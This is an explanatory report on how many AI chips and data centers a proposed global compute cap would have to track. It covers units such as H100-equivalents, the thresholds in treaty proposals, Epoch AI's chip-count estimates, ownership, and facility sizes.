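# How many AI chips and data centers a global compute cap would have to track

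## What would a global compute cap have to count?

A global compute cap is a proposed international limit on how much computing power ("compute") anyone may use to build artificial intelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) used the term for a worldwide ban on AI systems that exceed a fixed amount of compute, and several groups have since published plans with specific figures. Most of these groups fear that companies will build AI far more able than people before anyone knows how to control it. No such treaty exists, but the plans are detailed enough to examine what inspectors would have to find.

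Enforcers of a global compute cap would have to find hardware. A modern AI model is a set of billions or trillions of numbers, and training adjusts them over and over until the model does well at some task. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do the arithmetic for this quickly. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip, and Google's TPUs are another family. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. A data center is a building that houses computers along with their power supply, cooling and networking. One data center may hold several clusters, and many hold no AI chips at all. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chiller plants, while 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling outside (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

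### From a limit on training to a list of chips

Most of the proposals want to limit the total arithmetic that goes into training one model. Nobody can see that total from outside. Inspectors could read a developer's own logs, but rival states would not trust those logs. But a machine of known speed can do only so much arithmetic in a given time, and machines are physical objects in buildings. So a limit on training becomes enforceable if inspectors know about every set of chips large enough to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten's general principle is that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement has to be under control.

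*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, gives the usual reasons for monitoring compute rather than the other ingredients of AI. Developers cannot do without compute, and the amount used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips also take up a lot of space, so inspectors can monitor a hall full of them far more easily than a dataset or an algorithm.

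Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a cap would have to count existing chips as well as new ones, even if new production soon dwarfs the old stock. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, and their draft treaty is the most detailed of the proposals. In their view, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, since a state could hide enough to train a forbidden model even if those chips were a small share of the world total. They also think voluntary registration would not be enough, because China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, and vice versa.

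A cap can also apply to the machines directly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes "FLOP caps", which restrict the total operations an actor may use, from "hardware caps", which restrict the capacity of the hardware. Several of the proposals below combine the two, which causes problems with units.

### FLOP, FLOP/s, TPP and the H100-equivalent

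FLOP counts arithmetic operations ("floating-point operations") in total. FLOP/s is how many a machine performs each second. The two are related as distance is to speed:

total FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches on real work. FLOPS sometimes means floating-point operations per second, but it is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP.

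A figure in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless it comes with a precision. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and shorter numbers go faster: an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. US export rules deal with this through total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Scher and colleagues use the same measure and write it as

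TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The 2 is there because each such step is one multiplication and one addition. An H100 manages 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the speed doubles, the bit length halves and the TPP stays where it was.

The H100-equivalent puts all this into one unit. In the MIRI draft it equals 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,824. This TPP is easy to confuse with the combined speed of sixteen H100s, which is 15,824 TFLOP/s, because the first multiplies 989 by 16 bits and the second multiplies it by 16 chips. The TPP of sixteen H100s is 253,184.

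Because chips differ so much in speed, a count of physical chips and a total in H100-equivalents can rank two sites in opposite orders. Suppose site A holds 1,000 new chips with a TPP of 47,472 each, three times that of an H100, and site B holds 4,000 older chips with a TPP of 3,956 each, a quarter of an H100. An inspector would have four times as many serial numbers to check at site B, but site A would have 3,000 H100-equivalents and site B only 1,000. A treaty needs both figures. The MIRI draft sets its threshold in H100-equivalents, but it would also require states to submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another.

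Another weakness of the unit is that it measures peak speed, and two sites with the same peak speed can do different amounts of useful work. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, which runs the memory-heavy and arithmetic-heavy phases of a model on separate sets of chips. This raises utilization considerably without changing peak FLOP/s. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, note that memory speed and the bandwidth between chips also affect what a cluster can train. They would still keep FLOP and FLOP/s as the trigger, because the finer measures are too complex and variable to write into a rule, and Scher and colleagues largely agree. That seems right for counting, as long as nobody treats a total in H100-equivalents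 as a precise measure of what the chips can do.

### The thresholds in the main proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four state thresholds. One is the MIRI draft. Another is *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and co-authors to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the third, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for hard caps on both training and running AI models. In the fourth, Al Ramiah and colleagues describe their scheme as a "pause button" for large training runs.

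The table gives their limits. The last column is this report's own calculation of each FLOP/s figure divided by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored, licensed or registered above | Limit on clusters or speed | Same limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | Larger clusters only in declared, monitored facilities | 16 |
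| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s; license above 10^17 FLOP/s | about 10,000; about 100 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban on running a model above 10^20 FLOP/s; stricter hardware checks for clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s | about 100,000; about 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | 10^20 FLOP/s, as a figure that other proposals cite | about 100,000 |

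If a proposal's authors had 8-bit operations in mind, the H100 figures fall by half.

Two of the entries need care. Koopmanschap and Barten list Aguirre's 10^20 as a strict limit on processing speed, which a reader could mistake for a limit on cluster size. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* show that it applies to inference, the running of a finished model, and caps the rate of computation behind that model's successive outputs. Aguirre's rule for clusters is set at 10^18 FLOP/s. Chips in a high-speed cluster of that capacity would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Koopmanschap and Barten also record Al Ramiah and colleagues' 10^25 FLOP as a strict ban, and Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so that reading has some authority. But in its own discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling that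 regulatory proposals "often cite", and developers who crossed it would face closer scrutiny.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Both rules attach requirements to models but still allow developers to train them. MIRI would prohibit training at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

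How much a cap would have to count depends less on its training bans than on the smallest cluster that somebody has to know about. That minimum is 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft, about 100 in *A Narrow Path* and about 1,000 in Aguirre's scheme.

### How long sixteen chips would take

Scher and colleagues at MIRI justify a size threshold of 16 H100s by how long it would take that many chips to reach the training threshold. They assume that someone keeps the chips outside the monitored system and trains with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic.

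- An H100 performs about 1,978 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit speed.
- Half of that, at 50% utilization, is 989 TFLOP/s.
- Sixteen chips then deliver 15,824 TFLOP/s, or about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.
- Dividing 10^22 by that rate gives about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- Dividing 10^24 by it gives a hundred times as long, about 730 days.

So an undeclared group could reach the monitored level in a week but would need two years of uninterrupted running to reach the banned one. The MIRI draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or the operations performed, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

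The same division works for the other proposals (own calculation, at the stated FLOP/s). A cluster at the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path*, 10^17 FLOP/s, would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which training needs a license. At Aguirre's threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 116 days. Ordinary training runs can last that long, so a developer just under his cluster threshold could reach the registration level without facing the stricter hardware checks. Aguirre would still require owners to report the total computation done on their hardware, and his scheme relies on those reports much more than MIRI's relies on owners' statements.

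These waiting times assume one cluster working alone. Someone who could train across ten separate sets of 16 chips would cut two years to about ten weeks.

### Why MIRI chose these numbers

MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do than how much compute is used to train them. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. A limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, can apply before training starts.

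MIRI admits in a separate post about the thresholds that where to set the limit on training compute is a guess. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's error on test text shrinks as training compute grows, but not what abilities the model will have at a given error. They also hold only while algorithms and data stay the same, and both are currently changing. MIRI therefore chose a ban at 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the compute used to train models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It also calls the choice a gamble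 that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins.

Improving AI methods are a second reason to set a low limit. The team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and they imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after they wrote. A limit that looked cautious in 2025 would have lost much of its margin by then.

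The lower threshold is 10^22 FLOP because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless, and because it is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer could still train, but only with approved techniques and with inspectors checking the code. The team hopes that monitoring this range would also show how fast algorithms were improving despite the treaty's ban on research. There is a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and the weights of many of them are openly available. A treaty cannot recall those weights, but it can try to stop people from substantially improving the models.

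A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI's team gave this little weight, and concedes that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. One reader of the post objected that if 10^20 FLOP turned out to be enough for a superintelligence, which the reader thinks possible, a single H100 could do the training in little more than a day, and a plan that depended on enforcing the limit would be hopeless. The case for counting chips does rest on the assumption that dangerous training needs a lot of them. Even under that assumption, negotiators could raise or lower MIRI's numbers by a factor of ten without contradicting the evidence, and the team expects the figures to change.

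### What makes a set of chips a cluster

A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents needs a rule for which chips to add together. The MIRI draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" whose "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory" is "greater than 16 H100-equivalents". For memory, the threshold is 1,280 gigabytes.

Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

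- they are "physically co-located";
- the bandwidth between their servers, added up, is "greater than 25 Gbit/s";
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The first condition is the strictest in practice. Under it, an owner cannot avoid being counted by unplugging the cables between servers in the same building. The draft's examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, which hold 24 chips. Two such servers hold exactly 16 chips, just too few to count. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server counts, as do a pod of 32 Google TPUv6e chips and every supercomputer.

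The 25 Gbit/s condition covers chips in different places that are connected by a fast link. Scher and colleagues set it above the speed of internet connections outside data centers so that households and small offices would not meet it. They chose the 16-chip threshold with similar users in mind, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that much computing power. Some critics consider this threshold too low, but the draft allows it to be lowered to 8 if 16 proves too permissive.

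States would have 120 days to gather all covered clusters into declared facilities, and could not split a cluster during that time to bring it under the limit. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they were, provided that nobody combined them or moved them between sites to avoid monitoring.

The count also depends on which chips are in scope. Koopmanschap and Barten include only AI accelerators, leaving out consumer graphics cards. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they go by capacity and would monitor any set of chips that could train or run AI models and exceeds the threshold, whatever use its maker sold it for.

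### Dozens of sites or tens of thousands

The size threshold affects how many sites inspectors must know about more than any other treaty term. At 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would track only the largest AI data centers, probably dozens of sites. Owners have publicly reported many of these, and they are hard to hide. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 10 megawatts, Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide. At 100 H100-equivalents, about 0.1 megawatts, the same estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. These figures count data centers of every kind by power. Most of the small ones may hold no AI chips, but inspectors cannot tell which until someone checks. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would draw about 16 kilowatts at the same ratio, well below the smallest size in the estimate.

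Smaller data centers are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They went no lower than 16 chips partly because anything smaller looked even less feasible.

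## How many advanced AI chips are there, and how is the number estimated?

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. A monitoring body would need an independent total like this one to judge whether owners and states had declared all their chips.

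No chip maker publishes a full list of what it has sold, so Epoch's researchers work backwards from money.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power and reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database starts from the revenue Nvidia labels data-center "Compute", which excludes gaming cards and the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, $102.3 billion in the next, and $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of the year after that. Epoch subtracts the 1% to 5% of this that comes from software and cloud services.

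The researchers then divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives give parts of it when they present results. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, about a third of its data-center revenue. Blackwell is the generation after "Hopper", which includes the H100. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue.

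Prices are harder to estimate because large buyers negotiate in private. Epoch collects press reports, analysts' estimates and occasional remarks by executives, and sets a range for each model and year. For 2024 it uses $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 (an H100 with more memory). For the Blackwell B200 it uses $33,000 to $42,000.

Dividing revenue by price gives a number of chips. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, makes a simple example (own calculation from Epoch's inputs):

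- Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025.
- Epoch's price range for that year is $10,000 to $13,000, with a middle value of about $11,400.
- At the middle price, that is about 404,000 chips. Across the whole range it is 354,000 to 460,000.
- An H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against 15,824 for an H100, so it counts as 0.15 of an H100.
- The 404,000 chips therefore come to about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

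Epoch converts between chips by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. For most chips this gives the same ratio as TPP, but it can give a different one when the maker has published few specifications. The Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, counts as 0.26 of an H100 on the 8-bit figure Epoch uses. It would count as 0.28 on an analyst's figure for its TPP and 0.35 on a reported 16-bit speed (own calculation). Negotiators would have to settle such cases chip by chip.

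Every input is uncertain, so for several chipmakers Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges. It then reports the median result and a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* database, most of these ranges span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction.

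Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which complicates Epoch's method of dividing revenue by chip price. One estimate puts the price of an eight-chip H100 server about 38% above the price of its chips, so Epoch would count far too many chips if all customers bought their servers directly from Nvidia. Most customers seem to buy servers from other companies that assemble them, such as Dell and Supermicro, so Epoch only widens its price ranges a little.

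### The other makers

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their production. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025 and told investors that roughly 65% of it came from custom chips. Epoch attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. Nobody publishes TPU prices, so Epoch estimates them by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making each chip. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. Epoch's middle estimate for the price of the v7, the newest TPU of 2025, is $12,000, while one research firm put it at $8,000.

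The estimated split between TPU generations is based largely on conversations with experts, and it strongly affects the estimate of total computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had been switching to new generations faster than it had assumed, and also made smaller changes to its estimates of Broadcom's margins (*Changelog* for the sales data, 2026). These revisions raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their total computing power by 36%.

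AMD said it earned more than $5 billion from its Instinct AI chips in 2024, and Epoch bases its AMD estimate on that statement. Epoch is less sure about 2025 because AMD's accounts combine the chips with ordinary server processors.

For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates, which disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. Epoch suspects that the government's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China, and settled on about 800,000. Cambricon's chips are easier to count because its annual report gives unit sales, which were 117,436 in 2025. Epoch subtracts about 7,000 small chips for other uses, which leaves about 110,000 of the Siyuan 590.

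Epoch's estimate leaves out several makers, including Meta, Microsoft (which makes the Maia chip), Intel (the Gaudi line), and the start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, most of which are probably much slower than an H100. Epoch thinks all the makers it omits together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but describes its research on most of them as limited and shallow. It also leaves out gaming cards, chips for self-driving cars, and older chips, because its Nvidia data begin in 2022, Google's in 2023 and the others' in 2024.

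### Testing the estimates

The best test of the method came in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, and Huang counted the pieces, so his figure means 3 million Blackwell chips by the usual count. Epoch's model had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, so its Blackwell figure was about 15% low. Epoch's researchers think they may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set Blackwell's price too high.

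The Amazon estimate was much less accurate. Most of the known Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs, are in data centers that serve Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Epoch used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two of these sites held about a million Trainium2 chips. It then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips these were, and published a total of 2.5 million in January 2026. A month later Amazon announced that "1.4 million chips" had "landed", and Epoch cut its figure in March. Much of the error was probably in the guess about chips elsewhere. If a treaty body had compared an honest declaration from Amazon with the first estimate, it would have searched for 1.1 million chips that did not exist.

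A separate estimate, based on the supply chain, came much closer. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. It based the forecast on Amazon's share of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Epoch's revised timeline also has 1.1 million deliveries in 2025, after about 300,000 in 2024. One good forecast may be luck, but packaging is a promising check because so few factories do it.

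Packaging capacity also puts a rough ceiling on the world total. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used about 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, and a similar share of the fast memory that AI chips need. If Epoch had overcounted their chips for that year by much more than 11%, its count would have implied more packaging than existed (own calculation, assuming the capacity figure is right). This check can't detect an undercount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the component estimates build on the sales data, so the check isn't fully independent either.

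Chip counts can also be estimated from data center power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides this by the power that each kind of server draws to get 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A calculation based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on rented computing in 2025 gives 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. The power method relies on Epoch's estimate of which chips Nvidia was selling, but not on what they cost.

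The same calculation roughly works for the whole world. Nvidia's recent chips deliver about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 20 million H100-equivalents would draw about 21 gigawatts before cooling and other overheads (own calculation). Older chips would draw more for the same computing power. Somala and three colleagues put the total capacity of AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. Some of them also work on the chip counts, so the rough agreement mostly shows that Epoch's figures are consistent with one another.

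### Why the published totals differ

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated the stock of Nvidia chips at about 4 million H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips combined. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that release to 8 January 2026. By spring the total was about 20 million.

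The estimates of 15 and 20 million differ mostly because they cover different periods. The January release used Nvidia revenue only up to October 2025, and Epoch has since put sales up to the end of September at about 16 million. Chip makers then sold about 4 million more in the last three months of the year. Revisions account for some of the rest. The new TPU figures added computing power, while the Trainium2 correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents (own calculation).

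A figure of 21 million comes from an error in Epoch's second dataset, which was published in April 2026 and covers who owns the chips. The dataset double-counted some Nvidia chips owned by the software and cloud company Oracle. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for that dataset records that fixing this on 15 April removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total.

These numbers are now old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an update to the sales database on 24 November 2026, and the newest quarter in its summaries is the third of 2026, when Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, worth 2 million H100-equivalents. The summaries give no world total for that date, but a rough estimate is possible. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If quarterly sales grew at that rate from the 4 million H100-equivalents of late 2025, makers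 sold about 19 million more in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 39 million by the end of September. If sales stayed flat at 4 million a quarter, the total would be 32 million (own calculation, from rounded figures). With growth, the TPU shipments would be a quarter of all sales in the third quarter, which is plausible, since Google already held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

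### Physical chips

Inspectors would check serial numbers on physical chips, whereas H100-equivalents measure computing power. Epoch publishes physical counts alongside its totals, and the table lists them by model. Figures marked with an asterisk are this report's own calculations, which divide estimated revenue by Epoch's price ranges.

| Chip | Physical chips | Sales period | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
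|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.75–1.1 million* | Feb 2022 – Jan 2023 | 0.32 | 0.2–0.4 million |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | to Oct 2025 | 1 | 4.3 million |
| Nvidia H20 | about 1.4 million* | 2024 – spring 2025 | 0.15 | 0.2 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.6 million | to Oct 2025 | about 2.5 | 4.0 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.94 million | to Oct 2025 | about 2.5 | 2.4 million |
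| Google TPUs | 3.2–5.6 million* | 2024–2025 | varies | about 3.7 million |
| AMD Instinct | 0.5–1.0 million* | 2024 – Sept 2025 | varies | 0.46 million at Meta alone |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million | to end of 2025 | 0.66 | 0.9 million |
| Older Amazon chips | 0.2–1.0 million | 2024 | about 0.2 | up to 0.2 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.6 million | 2024–2025 | 0.35 | 0.2 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.65 million | 2024–2025 | 0.77 | 0.5 million |
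| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.14 million | 2024–2025 | 0.26 | 0.04 million |

The calculated rows are rough. The A100 row treats all of Nvidia's compute revenue in that fiscal year as sales of A100s or their Chinese version. The H20 row adds the spring 2025 sales to analysts' estimate of a million chips in 2024. The TPU row assumes Google paid an average of $2,700 to $6,000 per chip in 2024 and $4,100 to $6,000 in 2025. The AMD row assumes average prices of $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $25,000 in 2025.

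The physical chips total 16 to 20 million. That leaves out what Nvidia sold in the last two months of 2025, its A100s and China-only H800s from most of 2023, and TPUs sold before 2024, so the real number at the end of 2025 was probably somewhat higher. The last column adds up to about 17 million H100-equivalents, in line with Epoch's estimates of 16 million for September and 20 million for December.

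The numbers of physical chips and H100-equivalents happened to be close at the end of 2025, which makes some quoted figures hard to interpret. Koopmanschap and Barten credit Epoch with a total of 20.2 million "chips". They probably mean H100-equivalents, because Epoch's headline total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million in that unit, but the figure alone can't settle this, since a full physical count might be similar. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a similar line from the *New York Times* of 29 July 2026, which credited Epoch and reported "about 20 million A.I. chips" in data centers "today". That figure also matches the total for the end of 2025, and by late July it would have been well out of date.

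The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, so total computing power is now growing much faster than the number of chips. This would help inspectors, whose work depends partly on how many chips they have to identify.

### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch tries to count chips that are ready to install, and many of these are not yet running. A buyer first has to put them in servers, connect them, and provide enough power and cooling. The seller may record the revenue before the buyer receives any chips.

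CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025 it took weeks. For the whole delay between sale and use, Epoch's researchers use a range of half a quarter to two quarters. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. They estimate that 69% of the computing power Google owned was running, with a range of 55% to 88%.

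On these figures, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents were in warehouses, on trucks or in data halls without power on the day of the count. A treaty that covered only working clusters would miss between a fifth and two-fifths of the world's AI chips. MIRI's draft treaty also covers unconnected chips, but many could still be in transit when its 120-day deadline passes.

Epoch does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. It assumes an AI chip lasts three to six years, so some from 2022 may already be out of use. Because the stock has grown fast, this has little effect on total computing power. If every A100 in the table had been scrapped, the world's computing power at the end of 2025 would have been reduced by less than 2%, but the number of chips would have fallen by about a million, or about 5% (own calculation). The drop in the chip count would matter more to inspectors,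 because they would have to establish what had happened to each of those chips.

### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data starts from Nvidia's disclosures to investors, which show roughly what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Analysts at firms such as Bloomberg and Omdia estimate how that half divides among the companies, and Epoch adjusts their estimates to fit each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-center sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% or 8% to Oracle. Epoch then adds the chips each company designs itself, which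 puts Google first overall, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, although it buys fewer Nvidia chips than Microsoft or Meta does.

A global count would be fairly easy to start, since asking five companies for their totals would cover 14 million H100-equivalents. The other 29% was nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 360,000 sets of 16 H100s (own calculation). Epoch has no complete breakdown of who owns these chips.

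The companies that train the best-known models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, mainly from larger technology companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips owned by their parent companies, which also need them for advertising and other products. Epoch therefore keeps a third dataset, published in September 2026, on who uses the chips. The shares in the table are this report's own calculations and assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

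| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.6–0.7 million (May 2026 estimate) | none given | 4% |

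Together these five used about 6 million chips, well under half of those in operation. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because they depend on a guess about how each parent company divides its computing power. Still, a compute cap that tracked only the leading developers would miss most AI chips. Many of the others run recommendation systems, smaller companies' models or image and video generators, and their owners could in principle use them for training instead.

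Epoch's researchers tracked chips through customs records and concluded that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Epoch's ownership data have included an estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips since April 2026, but they do not count chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

The 10% understates how much work inspectors would have in China, because the chips there are slower. Between 2024 and 2025, Huawei and Cambricon sold about 1.4 million AI chips, and Nvidia sold about 1.4 million H20s for the Chinese market. Those 2.8 million chips equal about 1 million H100s in computing power, or roughly a third of an H100 each (own calculation). A Blackwell chip in an American data center equals about two and a half H100s. For the same amount of computing power, inspectors would therefore have to identify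 about seven times as many chips in China as in an American data center that uses Blackwell chips.

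## How many facilities lie above each size?

Nobody has published a census of the world's AI sites by size, and the public sources count different things. A 2023 survey estimated how many data centers of every kind exist above certain power levels, but most of those hold few AI chips or none. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI sites and has a broader dataset of AI clusters that owners or journalists have publicly mentioned. Neither dataset goes much below 1,000 H100-equivalents. For smaller sites, one can only calculate how many the remaining chips could fill.

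### Power as a measure of size

Data center owners rarely publish their facilities' computing speed, but building permits often show the power supply, and outsiders can estimate power from the cooling equipment. Researchers therefore tend to describe size in megawatts (MW). *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim 2023), a survey of the data center industry, calls power capacity one of the most useful proxies for computing capacity.

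Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Pilz and Heim calculate that a 20 MW data center could power 15,686 H100s, or about 7,800 per 10 MW, because an Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW. That assumes all the power reaches the servers. They estimate that cooling and other support take 10% to 40% of it, which would leave enough for 4,700 to 7,100 H100s per 10 MW (own calculation).

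Newer chips do more computing per watt, which raises the figure again. The table compares four sites using a September 2026 copy of Epoch's data that Globaia (2026) made for an interactive chart. IT power is the power for the computing equipment alone, without cooling. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

| Site | Main chip | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW | IT power for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
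|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | H20 | 32,000 | 169 MW | about 190 | 53 MW |
| Microsoft SAT14, Texas (first building) | H100 | 13,000 | 19 MW | about 680 | 15 MW |
| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | B300 | 46,000 | 41 MW | about 1,130 | 9 MW |
| CoreWeave Norway | B200 | 51,000 | 42 MW | about 1,210 | 8 MW |

Epoch usually works out the chips from the power or the power from the chips, so these ratios are its conversion factors, not independent measurements. They still show that the 10 MW rule fits the B200 and B300 better than the H100 itself. A threshold in megawatts would count Alibaba's site as four times the size of CoreWeave's, although Alibaba's has less computing power.

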